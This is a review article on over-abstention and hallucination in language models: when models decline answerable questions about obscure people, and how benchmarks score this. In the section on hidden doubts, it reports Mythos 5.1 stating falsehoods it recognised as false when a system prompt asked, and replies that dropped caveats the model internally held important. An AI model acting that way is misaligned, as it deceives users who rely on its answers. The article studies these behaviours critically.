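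Wang and colleagues then tested whether the model would abstain without being told to. During training, only half of the prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and the test prompts left it out. The model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

The likely cause is the same one that made Jha and colleagues' attempt fail on open maths problems. If the model rarely abstained on training prompts that lacked the instruction, the reward had few abstentions to reinforce, and the model could have learned to abstain only when given the instruction. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their result concerns unanswerable questions, not obscure ones.

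Shi and colleagues, Jha and colleagues, and Bottman and Oblomkov all use prompts that invite the model to abstain, so their abstention rates apply when users or developers do the same. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the hidden text a chatbot receives before each conversation. This can work for a company that runs its own chatbot, but people who download an open model can leave the instruction out.

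## Tests of over-abstention on real but obscure entities

When a model that has learned to say "I don't know" declines a question about a minor author, it may be unable to answer or may be declining a question it could have answered correctly. The abstention rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to make the model answer the questions it declined. The distinction matters most for obscure entities, because a model can answer few questions about them correctly, and a handful of mistaken abstentions can withhold a large share of those answers.

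### Asking again without the option to abstain

The forced-answer test asks questions in two passes.

1. **Ask every question with a prompt that allows abstention**, and record which ones the model declines.
2. **Ask the declined questions again with a prompt that demands an answer.**
3. **Grade the forced answers.** Each right one marks a known question that the model declined.
4. **Divide by all the known questions**, which are those the model got right in either pass.

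Model B from the earlier example, for instance, withheld 7 of its 35 known answers.

In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 16 models with SimpleQA. In their second prompt, they gave ten worked examples, all with answers, and told the model to answer every question. They counted any refusal to this prompt as wrong.

The method assumes that the second prompt changes the model's willingness to answer and not its knowledge. Pan and colleagues checked this by comparing a model's answers to questions it had answered under two different prompts. The two answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. The method still counts lucky guesses as knowledge, because it asks each question only once.

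### The Refusal Index

A prompt that makes a model more cautious increases over-abstention, even if the model's ability to recognise what it doesn't know stays the same. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed the Refusal Index to measure that ability alone. The index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting the question wrong. A model scores 1 if it is always more likely to refuse the harder of two questions, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

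Researchers usually see one reply per question, so they can't observe these chances directly. They estimate the correlation from four counts, which for Model B are:

| | Wrong when it answers | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained at first | 53 | 7 |
| Answered at first | 12 | 28 |

If Model B had picked its 60 abstentions at random, about 21 of them would have fallen on known questions, so 7 is a good result. To turn the counts into a score, the method supposes that every question has two hidden values, one for the model's leaning towards refusal and one for difficulty. It assumes that the pairs follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the first value passes a cut-off and errs when the second does. The totals (60% refused, 65% wrong) fix both cut-offs, so ρ is the only unknown, and the method chooses the ρ that makes the four counts most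 likely. For Model B that is about 0.82, and

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2) ≈ 0.80

None of the 16 real models came close. Their scores on SimpleQA ran from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of which date from 2024 or 2025. More cautious prompts mostly moved the models' cut-off for abstaining and hardly improved their scores. Across four prompts on five models, the abstention rate varied by 39% of its average, SimpleQA's combined score by 22%, and the Refusal Index by only 9%.

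The index ignores where that cut-off lies, so a model can score well and still over-abstain heavily. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.52 while declining 93% of the questions. The index also needs more questions than simpler measures to give a stable result. One published figure looks wrong, since Gemma 3 12B's score of 0.25 lies outside its own confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19. Pan and colleagues' results show that models are poor at choosing which questions to decline. They don't show whether training or obscurity makes this worse, because the study did not test models before and after abstention training and SimpleQA doesn't record popularity.

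### Conflicting labels in the training data

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of over-abstention in refusal-aware tuning data. Using the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, they identified two kinds of conflict.

A static conflict arises when nearly identical questions receive opposite labels. Suppose a model guesses that two little-known architects both died in Paris, and only one did. The model processes the two questions almost identically, but the training target is "Paris" for one and "I don't know" for the other. These opposing targets may lead the model to decline both.

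To measure this, Zhu and colleagues used the model's internal representations of the questions to match each question labelled unknown with the most similar one labelled known. A substantial share of the pairs had a similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. They argue that a tiny change in the representation can flip an answer from right to wrong, whereas the model's certainty changes gradually, so labelling by certainty should give similar questions similar labels.

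A dynamic conflict arises when the model becomes able to answer a question during tuning but its target is still "I don't know", because the labels describe the model as it was before tuning. Training then penalises a right answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on 1,000 questions it already answered reliably, then asking it the remaining questions again. Llama 3 showed some improvement on 69% of the MMLU exam questions that it had been more likely to get wrong than right.

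The figure for TriviaQA, whose open questions are closer to questions about obscure entities, was only 12% (5,034 of 42,457). The researchers counted any improvement and scored each question on ten sampled answers, so some of the improvements could be due to chance. Dynamic conflicts therefore probably cause less over-abstention on facts about little-known people than the headline figure suggests.

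### What CRaFT changes

Their remedy, CRaFT, filters the training questions before tuning.

1. **Score each question.** The model answers ten times, which gives a share of right answers and a measure of how similar the ten answers are.
2. **Rehearse.** A copy of the model trains briefly on questions that the model already knows, and then answers everything again.
3. **Drop the moving questions.** If the model usually got a question wrong but improved after the rehearsal, CRaFT discards it.
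4. **Keep the clear cases.** From the known questions it keeps those with the most consistent answers, and from the unknown ones those with the least consistent.
5. **Tune the original model** on the result, with four abstentions for every answer.

In the paper's diagram, step 3 removes only questions that improved, but in its written algorithm, step 3 also removes questions whose score did not change. The written version would discard any obscure fact that the model got wrong all ten times both before and after the rehearsal, which is the clearest kind of unknown question. A drawback of step 4 is that it gives no abstention target to questions on which the model confidently repeats one wrong answer.

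The researchers trained on TriviaQA and tested on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each cell gives the percentages right, wrong and abstained.

| | Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 54.0 / 46.0 / 0 | 29.3 / 70.7 / 0 | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0 | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0 |
| Prompt that permits abstention | 37.0 / 21.7 / 41.3 | 20.8 / 38.6 / 40.6 | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 | 31.1 / 38.6 / 30.3 |
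| Refusal-aware tuning | 41.3 / 18.3 / 40.4 | 16.2 / 27.6 / 56.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 |
| CRaFT | 38.5 / 12.9 / 48.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 / 61.8 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 |

CRaFT, which Zhu and colleagues present as a remedy for over-abstention, abstained more than ordinary refusal-aware tuning in three of these four comparisons. When two multiple-choice tests are included, it abstained more and gave fewer correct answers in seven of eight comparisons. Its advantage is that it makes fewer errors. On TriviaQA, the original Llama 3 could answer 66.8% of the questions correctly, but the CRaFT version attempted only 54.4%, so it must have declined at least 19% of the questions the original could answer.

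The researchers rank the methods by a score of their own, which simplifies to

score = right − wrong × (right before tuning / wrong before tuning)

The score's penalty for errors depends on how much the model knew at the start. For Llama 3, the penalty is 2.0 on TriviaQA but only 0.68 on Natural Questions. A set of very obscure questions would therefore have a very low penalty, although a false birthplace harms a user no less when the person is unknown. CRaFT beat ordinary refusal-aware tuning everywhere by this score. On Natural Questions, however, the CRaFT version of Llama 3 scored 0.4, about the same as a model that never answers, while the simple prompt scored 5.0.

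### Attempt rates on PopQA and TriviaQA

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) retrained three open models with older methods and compared the methods on equal terms. They trained a separate model for each question set. The methods included TruthRL, which scores abstentions separately, and the version of R-Tuning in which the model answers and then adds whether it is sure, with "unsure" counted as an abstention.

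Qwen 2.5 7B attempted 48.6% of TriviaQA questions and 15.2% of PopQA questions after R-Tuning, and 72.7% and 19.7% after TruthRL. Both versions attempted a much smaller share of PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. To judge whether these abstentions were warranted, we need to know how many of the questions the model could answer before abstention training.

The paper doesn't report the untuned Qwen model's accuracy on PopQA when it answers every question, but it can be calculated from the paper's other figures. The researchers had the model answer everything, then withheld its least confident answers until 19.7% remained. Of the remaining answers, 33.2% were wrong, as were 92.0% of the withheld ones. Overall, about 80.5% of the model's answers were wrong and 19.5% were right.

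TruthRL abstained on 80.3% of the questions, and the untuned model would have got 8.25% of those right. If we count those as known, TruthRL abstained on 6.6 known questions per hundred asked, about a third of the 19.5 known in total. The last column below shows the same calculation for the other models.

| Model and question set | Untuned model gets right | R-Tuning attempts | TruthRL attempts | Known questions that TruthRL declines |
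|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 60% | 48.6% | 72.7% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, PopQA | 20% | 15.2% | 19.7% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 8B, TriviaQA | 67% | 60.2% | 78.1% | 5% |
| Qwen 3 8B, PopQA | 22% | 25.2% | 20.1% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 81% | 73.9% | 90.1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 35% | 24.7% | 43.4% | 21% |

Most of the drop in attempts is warranted, since the untuned Qwen 2.5 model gets four in five PopQA questions wrong. But R-Tuning made the model abstain too often on both sets. Even if the model had attempted only questions it knew, it would still have declined about a fifth of the questions it knew.

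TruthRL's attempt rate on PopQA was 19.7%, close to the 19.5% of questions that the model knows. But about 29% of those attempts were wrong, and the model declined a third of the questions it could have answered. An attempt rate that matches a model's knowledge therefore doesn't show that the model is attempting the right questions.

By this measure, over-abstention was worse on obscure entities. All three models lost a much larger share of their known questions on PopQA than on TriviaQA, although their abstentions were no less accurate there. For Qwen 2.5, about 92% of TruthRL's abstentions on PopQA fell on questions the untuned model got wrong, compared with 86% on TriviaQA. The loss is larger because the model abstains on so many PopQA questions, and knows so few of them, that even a small rate of mistaken abstentions removes a large share of the questions it knows.

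Lucky guesses probably make the loss on PopQA look larger than it is. The researchers also don't break down the PopQA results by popularity. Some of the gap between the two sets may come from differences in their questions rather than from obscurity.

### Is the training to blame?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared abstention training with a method that leaves the model unchanged. The untuned model answers every question, and a separate program scores its confidence and withholds answers that score below a threshold. One such score, semantic entropy, is based on how closely ten more sampled answers agree in meaning.

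With the threshold set to match TruthRL's attempt rate, this method would have declined about 33% of the PopQA questions that Qwen 2.5 knew, compared with 34% for TruthRL. Averaged over three models and three question sets, 84.6% of its abstentions were on questions the untuned model got wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. Much of the over-abstention on obscure entities therefore seems to happen because the available signals separate known facts from unknown ones imperfectly, whether the model or an outside program decides.

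TruthRL had an advantage over the untuned model because training improved its answers. At the same attempt rate, 26.9% of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with 31.3% for the untuned model with semantic entropy. R-Tuning did worse than the untuned model with a threshold, which could be equally cautious without the tuning. At R-Tuning's attempt rates, 29.0% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.6% for the untuned model.

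### Rare names and invented names

Invented names are easier to produce in bulk than verified questions about obscure people, and some researchers hope to use them as a substitute. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and entities, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any name that appeared in Dolma, a public collection of training text with more than two trillion tokens.

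They then compared eight models on invented, rare and common concepts. Rare concepts appeared no more than 15 times in Dolma, and common ones at least 500 times. Each model answered questions about whether each concept existed, what it meant, and its date and place. Another model judged whether each reply was an abstention.

Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention on invented concepts correlated more strongly with abstention on rare concepts (0.755) than with abstention on common ones (0.322). Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can serve as a proxy for rare ones.

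A model that treats invented and rare names alike will either make up facts about the invented ones or over-abstain, withholding facts it knows about the real ones. The correlation can't show which happens, because the researchers did not check answers about rare concepts or force the models to answer the questions they declined. It also doesn't mean that models abstain equally often on both. If some models are generally more cautious than others, the two abstention rates would rise and fall together even if one were much higher than the other.

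Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B were the most cautious models on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more on common ones. This suggests that part of their good result comes from declining more often in general. Some of the abstentions on common concepts were reasonable, though. When a prompt asks where a scientific term "took place", the right reply may be that it has no location, and models gave this reply more often about common concepts than about rare or invented ones.

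### When the model has documents to read

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured both sides of the trade-off in a different setting, where a search system supplies documents. They used 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The answers to 700 of them are in a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki. The other 300 are about features added to the wiki later, such as copper horse armor.

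Three of the tested models had been trained to abstain. Trust-Align 3B, built on Qwen 2.5 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Trust-Align 7B and the reinforcement-trained Abstain-R1 3B also abstained correctly more often and attempted fewer answers than their original models.

Thakur and colleagues then compared these models with 27 others, run in 40 configurations. The trained models lay on or near the frontier, meaning the best correct-abstention rates that other models reached at each attempt rate. Tuning made them more cautious but did not move them past this frontier.

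A model on the frontier can still give up many answerable questions for a small gain in correct abstentions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on about 5 more of the 300 unanswerable questions but attempted about 246 fewer of the 700 answerable ones. Part of this difference reflects the limited ability of a 3-billion-parameter model, which cannot be expected to match a leading commercial one.

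The result applies only loosely to obscure facts that a model must recall, because the search system returned the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions. A model could therefore decline a question even when it had been given the answer. The study also didn't force models to answer, so it is unclear how many of the declined questions each model could have answered.

The researchers counted denials separately from abstentions. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen 3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would give no protection, although the item is real and gives 4 armor points. Across all configurations, denials made up 13.8% of replies to unanswerable questions when the models had documents and 32.4% when they didn't. A test that counts denials as abstentions would credit a model for telling users that a real but obscure entity does not exist.

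### When over-abstention is a fair price

An error usually harms a user more than "I don't know", so losing some right answers may be justified if it avoids many wrong ones. The figures for obscure entities support this view. The untuned Qwen 2.5 model would have correctly answered only about 8% of the PopQA questions that TruthRL declined, so answering them all would be worthwhile only if the penalty for an error were less than about 0.09 times the value of a right answer. For the declined TriviaQA questions, the limit is about 0.16. The tuned model lost a third of its knowledge on PopQA, but abstaining on the declined questions as a group was sensible at almost any realistic penalty.

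The objection is weaker as a defence of a particular method, because some of the loss of correct answers is avoidable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models only to answer accurately and then withheld low-confidence answers. On PopQA, with semantic entropy as the confidence measure, 23.4% of Qwen 2.5's answers were wrong, compared with 29.1% for TruthRL at the same attempt rate, so the model gave more right answers without attempting more questions. Semantic entropy adds computing time because it needs ten further answers to every question. A small classifier that uses the model's internal activity takes less computation, but it needs graded answers for training and barely beat TruthRL on PopQA (28.9% wrong).

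Abstention training also makes the tradeoff between errors and abstentions hard to adjust. The researchers varied TruthRL's reward for abstaining on Qwen 2.5. At −1, the same score as an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its attempt rate dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further changed the rate little. On PopQA it attempted 19.5% of questions at a reward of −0.5, 19.7% at 0 and 23.2% at +0.5, so it answered slightly more often when the reward for abstaining was larger. A developer who judges that users would accept more errors in exchange for more answers can't reliably make that change by adjusting the reward, as they could by moving a confidence threshold.

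To settle the question for a particular use, a developer would need three kinds of data:

- **The questions that users really ask**, with a measure of how obscure their subjects are. PopQA's mixture of famous and little-known subjects doesn't match any product's traffic.
- **Several forced answers to each declined question.** These show how likely the model was to be right, and comparing them with random guesses among plausible answers shows how much of that was luck.
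- **The consequences of each reply**, including whether users check an answer, act on it directly, or give up when the model abstains.

The last item sets the penalty, and it can differ greatly between uses of the same model. People researching local history may check every name against an archive, so a wrong lead does them little harm, while a wrong answer may seriously harm a publisher that prints answers without checking them. None of these studies measured what users did after receiving a wrong answer or an abstention.

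## Deployed models: who answers and who abstains

Companies that sell access to chatbots publish little about how they post-train them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, but its account of the training process includes only one sentence on post-training. The stated aim is an assistant that acts on the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Outsiders can therefore test only the finished models, and a difference between two companies' models could come from any part of their development.

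### Leaderboards that subtract errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a leaderboard in November 2025 that takes points off for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions, which they drew from academic and industry sources on 42 topics. Models answer from memory, without web search. The main score is

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

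The Artificial Analysis (2025) index scores an abstention as 0 and applies an error penalty of 1. At the index's launch, Artificial Analysis reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0. Anthropic's models led because they made few errors, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked where they did mainly because they answered more questions correctly.

The index is a model's accuracy minus its share of wrong answers, so the wrong share equals accuracy minus the index. The table uses this to calculate the wrong share for models that Artificial Analysis listed between March and September 2026. The last column gives the remaining share of replies, which equals the abstention share if every reply counts as right, wrong or an abstention. Rounding can move the calculated figures by a point or so.

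| Model | Listed in | Right | Index | Wrong (calculated) | Remainder (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | March | 56% | 16 | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 55% | 33 | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August | 61% | 37 | 24% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August | 65% | 43 | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% |

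Google's two Gemini models show how much the ranking depends on the scoring. On accuracy, Artificial Analysis placed Gemini 3 Pro first and Gemini 3.1 Pro second, one point behind. On the index, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about twice as high. It answered roughly 19 fewer questions in every hundred, with one fewer right answer and 18 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks ahead whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.06 points. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini differed similarly on SimpleQA, but there the more cautious model lost more right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

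A month later, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third on the index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusual because it abstains more than the older model with little drop in correct answers. In most trials of refusal-aware tuning, models lost many correct answers in exchange for fewer errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have learned facts that the older model lacked, and those gains would hide losses on questions that it could answer but now declines. Counting those questions would require forcing it to answer.

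### A rate that favours small models

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which news stories often quote on its own. It is the percentage of wrong answers, as opposed to abstentions, among the questions a model did not get right. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 failed to get 43 right and answered 37 of those wrongly, a rate of 86%. A blog post, *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), quotes the same figure from the leaderboard.

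Very small models do best on this measure. In August, Artificial Analysis ranked MiniCPM5-1B first, with a rate of 1%. A model can achieve that rate by abstaining on almost every question it can't answer correctly.

The hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all the questions a model did not get right, so it also rises when a model answers more questions correctly but makes the same number of errors. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. Gemini did not get 45 questions right, so its rate is 49%. Fable 5 got ten more right, which leaves 35 and raises its rate to 63%. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, ranks Fable 5 first on both accuracy and the index but 15th on hallucination.

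### The newest figures

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it describes as unreleased, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience version 1.1 among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis updated the benchmark on November 7, 2026.

The 4.2% could be a share of all questions, of attempted questions or of questions the model did not get right. In each case, the model gave at most about four wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 22 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the earlier version of the test. Some of the improvement may come from changes to the test. The figure also doesn't show how often the model abstains. A model that got 45% right and 4% wrong would abstain on about half of the questions, probably including some it could have answered.

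In the September list, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an index of 44 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 an index of 43. Fable 5.1 was right on 67% of the questions and wrong on 24%. The three most accurate models were all Claude models, the lowest at 65%, so Astra was right on at most 65% and wrong on at most 21%. With a penalty of 2 points per error instead of 1, Fable 5.1 would score about 19 and Astra at least 23.

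Legal work calls for a much higher penalty for wrong answers. Voss cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court sanctioned lawyers more than $110,000 for submitting 15 non-existent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Neither the index nor accuracy ranks models well for legal work.

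The rise in scores during 2026 comes mainly from greater knowledge rather than better abstention. Fable 5.1's index in September was ten points above that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leader in March. Fable 5.1 gave 12 more right answers per hundred questions, but also two more wrong ones. The number of false answers from leading models on questions of this difficulty has barely changed, at least until the Gemini 4 Carbon result.

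### Anthropic's own test

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the part of AA-Omniscience that Artificial Analysis has made public and reports a net score of 0.57, which is the same index on a scale from −1 to 1. The card has a chart of each model's right, wrong and abstained shares, but the accompanying text gives only the net score.

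Models with the same net score can behave very differently. A model that scores 0.57 might answer 57% of questions correctly and abstain on the other 43%, or it might answer every question and get 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong.

Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor, Mythos 5, have net scores within the margin of error of each other, but Anthropic reports that the newer model abstains less often and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis found the same shift between the public versions, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The share of questions that got neither a right nor a wrong answer fell from about 13% to 9%, and the extra answers split evenly between right and wrong.

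If the two models know roughly the same facts, the newer one answers additional questions and gets about half of them right. With an error penalty of 1, these extra answers leave its score about the same. The older model would be preferable for a user who minds wrong answers more than abstentions, although the newer one does better on most of Anthropic's other tests. If the newer model also learned new facts, it gets fewer than half of its extra guesses right on the questions it still doesn't know.

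The two sets of results also show that a score is hard to interpret without its test conditions. Fable 5.1 scored 43 on Artificial Analysis's full test, while Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, scored the equivalent of 57 on Anthropic's test, which used only the public questions. That 14-point gap is more than twice the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 in the August list. Some requests to Fable 5.1 about biology, cybersecurity and AI research also go to older Claude models, which may have written some of its answers.

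Anthropic also tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on a private set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of that model's system card, reports that the model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. That leaves 27% wrong, for a net score (right minus wrong) of 33, and means the model abstained on about a third of the questions it did not get right. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. Because the questions are private, outsiders cannot check whether they concern obscure names or difficult facts about well-known ones.

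Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September results describe a superseded model.

### Doubts that stay inside the model

Some of the remaining errors occur when a model is uncertain but doesn't express it. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. With Mythos 5.1, the company looked for similar behaviour using a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into a written description. A second Claude model used it to search transcripts for places where the internal activity differed from the reply. In one pattern it found, the reply left out a caveat that the model had treated as important internally.

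Anthropic ran the search on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model, so the results don't show how often this happens. But the finding agrees with Ferrando and colleagues' evidence that a small model can carry a signal for unfamiliar names.

A deployed model can also state something false because a company using it has instructed it to. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but judged the request to be low-harm. These errors look like confident guesses to the user, and a test of factual questions without such instructions would miss them.

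### People that few models recognise

AA-Omniscience asks difficult questions about economically relevant topics, but their subjects are not necessarily obscure. NameRank comes closer to testing what models know about obscure people. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi gave 36 models the names of 4,685 people and things, each with a short description such as a job and a field. They asked for about 150 words on each and told the models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. An entity's score is the share of the 36 models that gave at least one specific, correct fact that could not be guessed from the description.

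Many accomplished people scored close to zero. International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists averaged 0.12, so about four of the 36 models recognised a typical medallist. The engineers OpenAI listed as contributors to its GPT-5 system card averaged 0.09, compared with 0.40 for ordinary working researchers. Works also tend to be better known than their makers. The software library Tianshou scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22.

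The other models' responses varied. Li and Shi report that a typical model answers "unknown" when asked about an olympiad medallist, but that some models never refuse and confidently invent a biography. NameRank gives both replies zero, so a low score shows that few models know the person, but not whether a model will abstain or invent an answer. Li and Shi measured abstention separately, with a refusal rate for each entity.

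They first scored replies by how similar the wording was to a reference text. That method counted fluent inventions as recognition, so they switched to a model that judges whether a fact is true of the right person. Any automatic test that looks only for plausible text will have the same weakness. Even the stricter method gave invented research papers a score of 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what a paper is about.

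The models also tend to recognise the same people. Differences between entities explained 56% of the variation in results, while differences between models explained only 9%. If one leading model fails to recognise a professor, the others probably will too, so asking a second chatbot would not help much.

Some groups of professors are more at risk than others. Computer science faculty in the United States averaged 0.64, compared with 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India. Citations do not fully explain such gaps, since faculty at MIT and Berkeley scored higher than faculty with similar citation counts at other American universities. A model that abstains whenever it lacks a fact will abstain more often about the Indian professors than about the American ones, while a model that never abstains will invent more of the Indian professors' biographies.

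Li and Shi then asked models which of two entities they recognised better. The answers correlated at about 0.6 with how widely known a name was across the whole panel, but had almost no relation to the knowledge that the particular model had demonstrated. The models did reliably prefer a real name they knew to an invented one. They can therefore do well on tests with fabricated entities while being largely unable to tell which real names they individually know.

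### A test that pays for partial biographies

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) generate new questions for each run from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. They ask the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these are his occupation, birthplace and children.

The test first uses a small model to check whether a reply is an abstention, which earns one point out of three. The program compares any other reply with a description of the entity. If the reply seems to be about something else, it scores zero. Otherwise, the program checks the three facts and gives one point for each correct one.

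Under that scoring, a model gains by answering whenever it expects to get more than one fact right. For a single question marked right or wrong, this would correspond to an error penalty of half a point. But a biography can be partly right. If a model knows that somebody was a painter but invents the painter's birthplace and children, and its overview resembles the reference description, the reply earns one point despite its two false facts, the same as an honest "I don't recognise this person".

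KGHaluBench's prompt also discourages abstention, since it contains the instruction that the reply "must include" the three facts and doesn't mention the option to decline. NameRank's prompt explicitly includes that option. The earlier comparisons of base and tuned models showed that the prompt strongly affects tuned models, so we should expect the same model to abstain more on NameRank than on KGHaluBench even if it knew equally little about both sets of entities.

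KGHaluBench adjusts for popularity, which most public tests don't. Robertson and colleagues estimate each question's difficulty from seven statistics, including page views, number of linked entities and page length. They then scale accuracy by difficulty, so a model gains no advantage if it happens to be asked about many famous people. However, the method loses the most obscure entities because it discards any with a missing statistic or fewer than three usable facts. Its first step, which filters replies, is also fallible. Human judges agreed with the filter's verdicts on 79% of replies and with the fact checks on 88%.

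### What companies say they want

Two of Anthropic's stated goals may conflict in practice on this subject. The honesty traits listed in *Honesty & Hallucinations* include not giving vague or heavily hedged replies to avoid controversy. Anthropic also reports net scores, which reward a model for declining when it is likely to be wrong. A model can in principle meet both goals, since "I don't know where she was born" is neither vague nor evasive. But a rater judging thousands of replies may find it harder to tell an admission of ignorance from an evasive reply, and Anthropic does not explain how its training separates the two.

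Microsoft's account of Phi-4 is specific enough to let readers connect a behaviour to a training decision, which nobody outside Anthropic can do for the change between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A company's choice of published measure is weaker evidence about training, because it shows what the company wants customers and regulators to see, and the company may have adopted the measure after training had finished.

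### Why rankings of companies don't isolate post-training

*Bigger models are not the way* uses the leaderboard to argue that training on large amounts of factual text teaches models to always have an answer. It contrasts hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 86% for GPT-5.5 with 28% for the smaller GLM-5.2. But the three models come from different developers, who chose different data and post-training, and GPT-5.5's size is an outside estimate. The two Gemini models are evidence against the argument. Li found earlier that accuracy on obscure facts rises with model size, and these two have almost identical accuracy, so they are probably similar in size. Yet one has a hallucination rate of about 91% and the other about 49%.

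Comparing two versions from the same company removes some of the differences, but the newer version can still have more recent training data, and its developer may have changed several stages of post-training at once. Scores can also change with reasoning effort. Opus 5 scored 37 on the index at its highest level of reasoning effort and 35 at the next level down, while GPT-6 Astra scored a point lower when it reasoned for longer.

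Published figures for a single model can also differ by more than those settings explain. The blog post gives Fable 5 a hallucination rate of 48% in June, but the model's accuracy and index in August imply a rate of about 63%. The two figures cannot describe the same run, so comparing one model's June rate with another's August rate could put the models in the wrong order.

### When the model can look things up

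Most people who ask a chatbot about a minor author now use a product that can search the web, but AA-Omniscience tests models without that tool. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and abstaining scores 0. Suppose also that a search deducts 0.1 points for time and money, and leads to the right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. Searching then scores 0.7 points on average, so answering from memory is better only if the model is more than 85% sure. Without search, answering is better than abstaining if the model is more than 50% sure. In this example, abstaining before searching is never the best option.

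The same unfamiliarity signal that could prompt "I don't know" could also prompt a search, so a model that is never uncertain gets no benefit from a search tool. Li and Shi point out that a model's memory determines what it says before any tool runs and what it returns when no search happens. Their result on self-reports is discouraging, because models that judge their own knowledge by a person's general fame would skip the search for a well-known person's obscure details.

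Search also introduces errors, because a page may be about someone else with the same name, or the model may misreport what the page contains. Anthropic tracks misreporting in its automated audits, in which another model runs about 4,100 simulated investigations of each Claude model. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, search results and earlier messages significantly less than its predecessors did, but it gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory. One kind of honesty can improve while the other gets slightly worse, so the AA-Omniscience score is a poor guide to how the model behaves when it has a page to read.

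There is less evidence on when a model should stop searching and abstain. The closest is Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft trial, but it used a fixed collection of documents. On the open web, a model can always search again, and an obscure person may have no page at all.
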